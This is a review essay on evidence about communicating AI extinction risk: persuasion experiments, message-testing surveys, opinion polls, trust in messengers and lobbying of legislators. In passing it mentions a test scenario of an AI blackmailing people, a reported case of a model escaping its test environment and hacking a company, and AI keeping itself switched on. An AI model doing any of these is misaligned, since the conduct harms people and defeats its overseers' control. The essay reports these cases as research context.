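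The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. It said that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". Participants' initial estimates had a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so, as the same reader suggested, people may simply have moved towards the experts' number. Quoting 5% to an audience that already believes 11% could therefore make it less worried.

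Appeals to experts can persuade people when the experts agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI. But those messages were about AI's benefits, and communicators cannot honestly claim a similar consensus on the probability of extinction.

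The messenger may matter as well. In the first round of *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), the consultancy Engagious told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. This was a dial test, in which people register their reactions while they listen, so it can't show whether conservatives would have accepted the same warning from someone else. Testing that would require a randomly chosen group to hear the warning from a different speaker. Participants supported all six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to persuade people about extinction risk to win support for rules.

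*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment, offers a little evidence on pictures, which creators have to choose for every thumbnail. People who read text presenting AI as a "Pandora's box" supported AI less than people who read about "social progress", but pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to their opinions. The pictures might still attract clicks, which the experiment did not measure.

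Researchers are starting to use video in these trials. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered in June 2026, assigns people to one of three video conditions and measures support for regulating AI. Most of its other outcomes concern jobs, income and redistribution, so it will probably reveal more about economic messages than about messages on extinction.

People's own reports of being persuaded deserve less weight than any of the results above, because people who have just read a warning can guess the answer the researcher hopes for. In the pilot that *Effective AI Outreach* describes, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned, which sounds far more impressive than 0.28 points on a five-point scale. AI Impacts included a dummy argument saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production,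 and participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.

### How long a change of mind lasts

Hou and colleagues questioned participants in the same session as the reading, and Hoes and Gilardi describe no follow-up. Experiments on other political subjects suggest that much of the effect would have faded. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in their views remained a month later.

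*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that attitude shifts had mostly faded when researchers contacted people again five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 percentage points to 0.4, and that of AI persuaders fell from 12.9 points to 1.9.

If the effect of existential headlines faded at the same rate as that of the chatbot conversations, the 0.28-point rise in Study 1 would shrink to 0.10 to 0.12 points after a month. At the rate for human persuaders, it would be about 0.01 points by the later follow-up. The effect of a headline read once may fade faster than that of a conversation in which people had to defend their views. Results from a single session therefore probably overstate the long-run effect of one video, though they may understate the effect of a campaign, because real audiences hear about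 AI repeatedly and small effects could build up.

The audience has also changed since these trials. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers tests with 8,255 Americans that ended in August 2024. Both of the main teams finished collecting data before September 2026, when warnings of extinction entered mainstream politics, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). In a Politico poll of 2,100 American adults from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw a real risk of AI destroying humanity and 17% thought it almost certain, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Politico: 63% американцев верят в вероятность ИИ-апокалипсиса*. Another headline may have little effect on people who have already heard the warning many times, and even a control group that reads nothing in the experiment has seen the news.

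### More worried is not the same as better informed

Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across their studies, including beliefs about AI's risks and benefits, belief in conspiracies, support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Hou and colleagues asked who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works. Neither team asked about the credibility of the person giving the warning, so the toy model's penalty for exaggeration is still a guess.

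Some trials measure trust in the technology rather than in the communicator. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read structured warnings about using chatbots for health information trusted the chatbots less than people who read no warning (2.73 compared with 3.13 on a five-point scale). They felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

A warning about extinction makes someone's belief more accurate by raising their concern only if they were not worried enough before. The median participant in the AI Impacts poll initially put the risk at 11%. That was already too high compared with the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers, so a persuasive warning would have made it less accurate, but it was about right compared with the 10% median from the following round. The researchers' mean estimates in the two surveys were 16% and 18%, and by that standard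 a modest rise would be an improvement. The expert-opinion argument failed to raise concern, but it may have been the best way to inform people of what experts think.

Not everyone accepts expert surveys as the standard for accuracy. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the survey because many of the questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. If he is right, moving public opinion closer to the survey results could make it less accurate.

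Researchers can avoid that dispute by asking about things with known answers, such as what a survey reported or what happened in an experiment. Hou and colleagues came close with their quiz on the Doomsday packet, which included a question on whether Anthropic's tests were artificial simulations or real deployments. At least 97 of the 100 readers got seven or more of the nine questions right, so people can read an alarming text and still get most of the facts right, at least for a few minutes. But the team used the scores only to exclude careless readers, and did not ask participants a month later whether the blackmail had happened in a simulation or in a real company.

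## Surveys of which AI messages people choose and which messengers they trust

Campaigners who want to compare many messages quickly usually run a survey. The main evidence for talking about jobs and children instead of extinction is one such survey, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which the Seismic Foundation released as a preprint in November 2025. It shows which messages people prefer when they see several together. The paper also draws conclusions about what will get people to act, but on much weaker evidence.

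### How MaxDiff works

Seismic's team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans using maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

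A respondent therefore read 60 messages (15 × 4), seeing each of the 18 about three times. Across the sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by its appearances. With invented numbers, a message picked 1,200 times as most compelling and 500 times as least compelling would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or +0.20. If people chose at random, they would pick each message about 875 times as most compelling and 875 times as least compelling, so it would score about zero.

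MaxDiff prevents people from giving every message the same high rating, which often happens with rating scales. But every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores average roughly zero however good the messages are. Some messages would score below zero even if all of them would persuade people to call a legislator, and one would still come first if none would. Replacing the jobs messages with three dull ones would raise the score for existential risk without making anybody more interested in it.

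### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. The paper concludes that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

The abstract overstates this result by saying existential risk did worst "across all demographics". In the results section, it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Transformer later wrote, citing Seismic, that existential risk is last on the public's list of AI concerns "across every demographic". That is a different claim, because people can worry about a subject and still find a message about it unappealing. The paper itself puts concern about losing control of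 AI at around 60% in various polls, including Seismic's own. In Seismic's poll, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, so by that measure people worry about losing control about as much as they worry about jobs.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero. Better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher, although Seismic found that the theme mattered more than the style of argument.

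The team wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact their representative, but the survey didn't measure whether anyone did. Participants in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be a better theme for a campaign. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, and focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

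The authors work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and Seismic, which exists to mobilise the public. The result supports the kind of campaign they favour. It may still be right, but someone without a stake in the answer should repeat the test. A better version would email each message to a random group of people and count how many contact a legislator.

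### Why extinction might put people off

The paper offers three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail. The first is that, according to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defend their existing worldview and dismiss whatever reminded them. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. The third is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Warnings about lost jobs or lonely teenagers are therefore easier to remember than warnings about an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

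The authors admit that applying these theories to AI is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence for it. Their own results only partly fit the theories. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are deadly and remote from most people's lives, did better than messages about mental health, which is much more familiar. Terror management theory also predicts that many people will dismiss a warning about extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk slightly increased belief in the danger.

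*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is another awkward case for the theory, because the paper lists it among the films that mobilised the public. The authors reply that nuclear war felt personal because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be true, but if a threat can count as personal because people have seen pictures of something similar, it is hard to say in advance which threats the theory rules out.

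The paper also uses Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk signed by many experts, but stayed very low overall. In August 2025, news of Raine's death produced far more searches for "AI suicide", and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. This evidence is suggestive, but searches mostly follow the news, and the authors call them a limited measure of what people think is important.

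Campaigners can combine several themes in one story. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describing the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and only then turning to catastrophe. Engagious says this worked with men and women on both the left and the right. The middle step gives people a real event to picture, which Seismic's respondents didn't have in October 2025. The story also largely answers the objection that leading with jobs hides a campaigner's real worry, provided the audience stays for the end. However, the focus groups were small, and a randomised test would need to compare this order with others.

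### The people Seismic would talk to first

Seismic also looked for audiences that were both worried about AI and politically active. In June 2025 it polled about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. For each of 15 questions, people placed themselves somewhere between two opposing statements. The team combined overlapping answers into fewer scales, then used a computer model to sort people with similar positions into 20 groups. From these, the team chose five whose members were more worried about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were also more inclined to take civic action.

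A press release from the Seismic Foundation names them as Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. The paper concentrates on two of them, and calls the Guardians "World Guardians":

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Typical members | Highly educated, often in mid-level technical jobs | More affluent, slightly older, socially progressive |
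| Main worries about AI | Their own jobs and finances | Future generations, warfare, politics |
| Usual political activity | Protests and other civic action | Voting and signing petitions |

These groups probably need different messages. Urbanites are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job, so a message about jobs suits them. Guardians feel fairly safe at work but worry about the wider world, and 60% of them think AI has too little regulation. They might respond better than the general public to a warning about the future of humanity. Seismic's message test can't settle this, because it was a separate survey of Americans four months later.

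Some of the five most promising groups out of 20 will have looked promising by luck, so a repeat survey would probably find people in those five somewhat less worried and less active. Any group also includes people who say they would act and then don't.

### How many people fear extinction

Pollsters get very different answers about extinction. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. In a follow-up poll, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

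Concern didn't rise steadily after that. MarketingProfs reports that only 36% were very or somewhat concerned in a YouGov poll from late 2024, although the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov then found that concern had increased again after March 2025. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. That is between the two figures for AI, so naming AI may not make much difference.

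Asking how likely extinction is, or how important AI is, makes a much larger difference. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The table compares this poll with others. Quotation marks show exact wording.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Whether there is a real risk of AI destroying humanity | 63% see one |
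| YouGov, October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% say at least somewhat likely |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% say likely |
| The Argument, May to June 2026 | The voter's two most important issues | 6% include AI |
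| Gallup (2026), July | "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" | Under 0.5% name computers or technology |

Some of these answers are compatible, since somebody who puts the risk at 5% could tell Politico that it is real and tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain because both questions were about likelihood. The polls differed in their wording and in who took part, and opinion may have changed in the months between them. A communicator can therefore safely say that "many Americans worry that AI could wipe us out", but the evidence doesn't support saying that "most Americans think AI will probably wipe us out".

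People can also answer vague questions in ways that seem contradictory. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 about using AI in science and technology. About 70% agreed that it would have harmful unintended effects, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is reasonable, but a headline that reported only one of these figures would be misleading.

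### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% of all voters thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. The headline's claim that these people "don't care" is unfair, because somebody can care about AI and still put healthcare and the cost of living first. Still, only about 2% of all voters thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of the people who expect extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Convincing more people that extinction is likely may therefore do little by itself to make AI a political priority.

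AI is less likely to come up in response to Gallup's question, because people have to think of an answer themselves. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned the advancement of computers or technology in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when 1% did. In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership and 12% named immigration. Gallup had no separate category for AI, and some of the 1% who said unemployment or jobs may have had AI in mind. Even so, AI was not what most people thought of first.

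More people express concern about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), half of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, about as many as were very concerned about people being unable to find work. By comparison, 73% were very concerned about food prices and 21% about the stock market. The poll ran from 28 September to 4 October, after that September's extinction warnings.

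In a September Emerson College poll, voters also put AI regulation among the main influences on their vote, according to *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, Kauno diena's Lithuanian report on the US midterm elections. But when Pew asked voters an open-ended question about what they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, 29% named the economy and no other subject got more than 9%. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that by late October the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

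People also tend to see AI as a bigger danger to others than to themselves. Eom and colleagues found that 49% chose one of the top two levels of risk for society, but only 24% did so for themselves. (These levels are "very or extremely risky" in their summary, but "mostly" and "very" risky in their table of answers.) There is a similar gap for jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while Saad (2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete.

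The second figure had risen by seven points in a year, so the threat may be starting to feel personal. But most workers still don't worry that AI will take their own jobs, so the self-reference effect may explain less of the appeal of jobs messages than Seismic suggests. People may simply care about what happens to other workers.

Futurion (2026), a Swedish think tank that repeated Seismic's research, found that Swedes consider war, terrorism and crime the biggest problems in society and expect AI to make all of them worse. A campaigner could start from one of those worries without first persuading anyone that AI matters, as long as the connection to AI is real.

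### Trust in scientists

In 2025 Viktoria Cologna, Niels Mede and colleagues published a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries, which found that most people in most countries trust scientists. Average trust was 3.62 on a five-point scale. While 78% considered scientists qualified, only 57% considered them honest, and 42% thought they pay attention to other people's views. A researcher may therefore gain more trust by taking objections seriously on camera than by listing qualifications.

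The survey also found support for speaking out. Eighty-three per cent of respondents wanted scientists to communicate with the public, 52% wanted them more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought they should not advocate specific policies. When Pew made Americans choose in October 2024, 51% wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates about scientific issues and 48% wanted them to concentrate on establishing the facts. Wording matters here too, since people can favour involvement in general but hesitate when the alternative is sticking to facts.

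Eom and colleagues asked Americans what share of the public debate on AI policy should go to different subjects, and the average answer was 57% for science and 42% for the public's values. A scientist can explain how a model behaves in tests, but how much risk society should accept is partly a question of values, and a parent or a priest may have as much to say about that as a scientist.

None of this measures trust in AI researchers specifically, many of whom work for the companies they warn about. Eom and colleagues also found that Republicans and Democrats see similar risks in AI but differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A campaign that relies entirely on scientists could therefore bring a partisan divide to a subject that has largely been free of one.

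### Trust in companies, officials, journalists and creators

People are more suspicious of AI companies. In Seismic's five-country poll, 42% said AI developers don't have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% said they do. In Sweden a year later, only 23% thought developers act in society's interest. But distrust of a company may not extend to an employee who resigns to criticise it, since that person is giving up money to speak. Pollsters could check this by asking about current and former staff separately.

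Officials also face public doubts. *California AI Compass* reports that 70% of Californians want strong, enforceable laws on AI and that they trust their state government considerably more than the federal government to act. Many also suspect that the industry has captured their legislators. Nationally, 79% worry that the government has no plan for industries that AI displaces, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). An official who warns about AI may therefore need to show independence from the industry before people take the warning seriously.

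Surveys about trust in journalists and creators mostly cover news in general rather than AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of American adults had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, and 37% had at least some trust in information from social media. Among adults under 30, the two were almost equal, at 51% and 50%. Young people may therefore believe a YouTube video about AI as readily as a newspaper article. But "social media" includes both well-known creators such as Hank Green and anonymous spam, so these figures are a poor guide to trust in any particular creator.

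Some people may now prefer to ask a chatbot. In a University of South Carolina survey, respondents expressed more confidence in AI tools than in political parties or media outlets.

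## Studies of newcomers and informed audiences

In most of these experiments and surveys, strangers spent a few minutes on a message they hadn't asked to see. Some outreach instead takes an hour of a willing audience's time, or goes to a few experts, students or legislators. Studies of this outreach are smaller and weaker, but they measure audiences that campaigners actually meet.

### A book talk at Harvard

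About 180 people came to the talk described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. One was that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

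Before and after the event, people answered an anonymous poll on how likely AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if nobody does much to impede the companies developing it. They chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Kestin and Soares matched both answers for 89 people and calculated averages from the midpoint of each range.

The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's abstract emphasizes the median, which rose from 50% to 70%, but this makes the change sound larger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

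Among people who attended a talk, agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. In a 2024 survey that used the same wording, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed, so people who choose to attend such a talk are clearly unusual.

The estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
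|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits the one person who had heard nothing, so the "newcomers" in this study are people who had heard a little. Their confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole sample.

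Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1 for the newcomers, based on nine people who changed their answers, all upwards. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of nine rises would have been (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. This is strong evidence that something pushed newcomers upwards, but the ratio would be the same whether the cause was good arguments, politeness or the mood of the room. Only two experts changed their answers, so their ratio is 2², or 4 to 1, which is weak evidence.

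The lack of a control group matters less than usual, because outside events probably didn't change many minds within an hour. The bigger problem is that people feel pressure to give the answer the speaker hopes for, and anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Also, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first poll didn't answer the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early, the reported increase is too large.

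Soares was also judging his own performance, since he was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limitations, but someone else should run the next study.

### Why newcomers moved more

The charitable explanation is that newcomers had more to learn. People who have heard an argument many times have already taken it into account, so hearing it again shouldn't change their views much. The less charitable explanation is that newcomers didn't know the standard objections and couldn't tell where the argument was weak. Both explanations predict the pattern in the table, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other.

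Kestin and Soares favour learning as the explanation because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they consider a sign of real belief updating. This isn't convincing, because a fluent but one-sided case would have the same effect. In Lisa Scharrer's experiments, easy science articles made readers more confident without making them better judges of the claims. Newcomers who learned how far researchers disagree about extinction might reasonably have ended the evening less sure of their own estimates.

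The results for self-described experts are also hard to interpret. The poll asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments, so an "expert" could be someone who has read a lot of Soares's work but never trained a model. All the familiarity groups started with similar estimates, far above the median for AI researchers. Kestin and Soares tentatively suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments raised in the conversation.

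The poll also asked about familiarity only after the talk. Someone whose view had just changed a lot may have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would produce part of the gradient.

Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by sending a random half of the audience to hear an equally able sceptic instead. If newcomers there moved as far towards the sceptic's view as the other newcomers moved towards the first speaker's, that would suggest newcomers tend to follow whoever is speaking.

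### Short readings for AI experts

Field's survey of 111 AI experts partly tests whether lack of knowledge alone holds down concern about AI risk, because many AI experts are newcomers to the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) If lack of knowledge were the only obstacle, these newcomers should have been easy to persuade.

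Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarises fears about AI that doesn't share human goals;
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warns mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as a baseline because it doesn't mention existential risk.

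Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." They also rated how plausible and convincing the text was.

Russell's text got the best ratings. Views moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and a dramatic scenario had much the same effect as an ordinary news article. Field suggests that experts respond better to arguments from other experts than to alarming scenarios. Vael Gates similarly found in around 100 interviews that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by people in their own field to philosophical material.

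The experiment was too small to show that the texts make no difference. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if they divided evenly. Groups that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times the average effect of fear appeals in Melanie Tannenbaum's review. Agreement with some statements also had limited room to rise, since 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

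Some participants explained their resistance in written comments. One dismissed the reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extrapolating from a graph. Both complaints were about the quality of the evidence, so more drama would probably have made these readers more resistant.

Field's experts therefore knew little about AI safety, yet their views barely changed, while the Harvard newcomers' views changed a lot. Technical knowledge may make people harder to persuade, but the experts also had only five minutes of compulsory reading, a much weaker treatment than the hour the newcomers spent with a speaker they had chosen to hear.

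### How people enter the field

To evaluate outreach meant to produce recruits, evaluators usually ask people already in the field what brought them there. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, has run such surveys. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports that respondents, who included staff at AI labs and promising people early in their careers, listed without prompts the four most important influences on their career paths. Some answered "my partner" or "inherent curiosity".

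Making the question open-ended was a good choice, because a list of books, courses and videos would have encouraged people to credit outreach for something their partner did. But one aim of the surveys was to evaluate the funder's own grants, and all the respondents had succeeded or looked likely to.

*How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with eleven researchers, has the same gap. A student can learn from it what successful people did, but not how many others did the same things and ended up elsewhere. This survivorship bias also affects an informal poll in which respondents named the YouTuber Robert Miles.

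Surveying only people who became safety researchers can make outreach look more effective than it was. Suppose half of 10,000 technical students watch a series of videos about AI risk, and 1% of viewers and 1% of non-viewers later become safety researchers. The field gains 100 researchers, 50 of whom watched the videos. A survey of those researchers would make the series look like a major route into the field, although it recruited nobody. To discover that viewers and non-viewers joined at the same rate, someone would also have to survey the 9,900 students who did something else.

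Surveys of established people also undercount newer routes into a community. In one survey of people in and around effective altruism, about 2% said a podcast had introduced them to its ideas, compared with about 7% in the movement's broader 2020 survey. The researchers who ran the first survey thought it had reached too few recent arrivals. Podcasts had brought in many people in 2020, mostly through Sam Harris's show, and those people hadn't had time to become established. A survey of senior AI safety researchers today would probably understate the role of short videos for the same reason.

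Even a person who joins the field because of a video may add less than one person to it. By one unpublished estimate, many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If a video persuades a good student to apply and the student gets in, another applicant is turned away. The gain is then the difference between the two candidates, plus whatever the rejected one goes on to do. The gain is larger when the recruit has a skill the field lacks or starts something that wouldn't otherwise exist.

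Fellowships could measure their effect fairly cheaply by choosing among borderline applicants by lottery, then comparing the careers of the winners and losers a few years later.

### Experiments on legislators

Researchers have run better experiments on politicians than on potential recruits. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. The researchers recorded who clicked on links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

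Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to conclude that stories work better. Emails about the ethics of AI did as well as emails about economic competition, regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Engagement was higher in states with less experience of AI policy, which resembles the pattern among the Harvard newcomers.

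A communicator can therefore tell legislators a true story about a person without losing their attention to a rival who offers more technical material. But opening a link doesn't show that a legislator would change a vote, and these emails didn't test warnings of extinction.

The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session. A presenter described research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32% of the towns whose mayors were not invited were using such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used them by ten percentage points.

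Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect averaged over everyone invited was about four points (0.379 × 10). That lower figure is the better one for comparing the cost of briefings with other outreach, because organisers have to invite people who never come.

In a separate experiment on early childhood programmes, Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials changed their beliefs more after seeing results from larger studies, though about a quarter didn't change them at all. At least some officials therefore notice the quality of evidence, which is encouraging for people who want to keep it exact.

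Reminder letters are cheap, and a mayor can order them alone. A British backbencher can't stop the development of superintelligence, and no trials show which AI law would work. The Brazilian result shows that politicians will act on good information about an easy policy, so it is an optimistic guide to what briefings on AI could achieve.

National legislators are harder to study. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, tested a programme that connects researchers with congressional offices working on child and family policy. An earlier pilot had looked promising but couldn't show that offices used more research, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology. The team therefore took 96 offices and randomly chose which ones would receive the programme's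 support. Offices with the support said they valued research more for understanding issues, though staff may have said so to please the people who had been helping them.

### ControlAI's briefings

Nobody has run a randomised trial of briefings on extinction risk, so ControlAI's campaign in the British parliaments is the main example. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them with the politicians themselves. Early on, staffers, MPs and the experts who had advised ControlAI all predicted that the word "extinction" would put politicians off.

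The wording of ControlAI's campaign statement probably helped prove them wrong. The statement reports that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and asks the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A politician can sign it without deciding how likely extinction is. It is blunt and accurate because it attributes the alarming claim to the people who made it.

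García Martínez also advises against changing the message for different parties, partly because politicians will notice the inconsistency, and recommends proposing something they can do. One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation of the threat to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who hadn't already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The pair compare the campaign with eight others and rank it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. Both belong to a community that works with ControlAI, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

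That ranking depends on which politicians are counted. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the remaining 93 sit in the House of Lords. The table gives yearly rates for ControlAI and two of the other campaigns: Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on European Union membership.

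| Campaign | All legislators per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI recruited MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge, but both of those campaigns had important advantages. Parliament had declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public wanted the referendum that the People's Pledge sought. ControlAI started with no contacts and an issue few politicians had heard of, so matching Zero Hour's rate is impressive.

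The campaign also allows a rare comparison between mass and niche outreach. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza and the co-author estimate produced between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with roughly two meetings per signature among politicians who weren't already supporters. But emails cost the organisation very little, and some may have helped secure the meetings.

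None of this shows how many politicians would have signed without the briefings. García Martínez credits part of the growth to deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. After about 40 or 50 politicians had signed, supporters began introducing colleagues, so some later signatories were responding less to the briefing than to people they trusted.

### Citations, hearings and policy text

Groups that address small audiences rarely get millions of views, so they measure their influence in other ways. Think tanks often count citations in official documents, which databases now make easy to find. One analysis covered 641,894 documents published by the US federal government and American think tanks between 1995 and 2021. But citations are an imperfect measure of influence, because officials may cite a report to support a decision already made, or change their minds after a conversation that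 no document cites.

Hearings and debates are closer to the goal. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti says the group's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Staff from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute testified in Canada, which is good evidence that these groups have access to legislators. It is much harder to establish whether Canada would have held similar hearings anyway, and few organisations have a reason to investigate.

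Access to legislators may also matter less than access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author found that British ministers had at least 530 documented meetings on AI with the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

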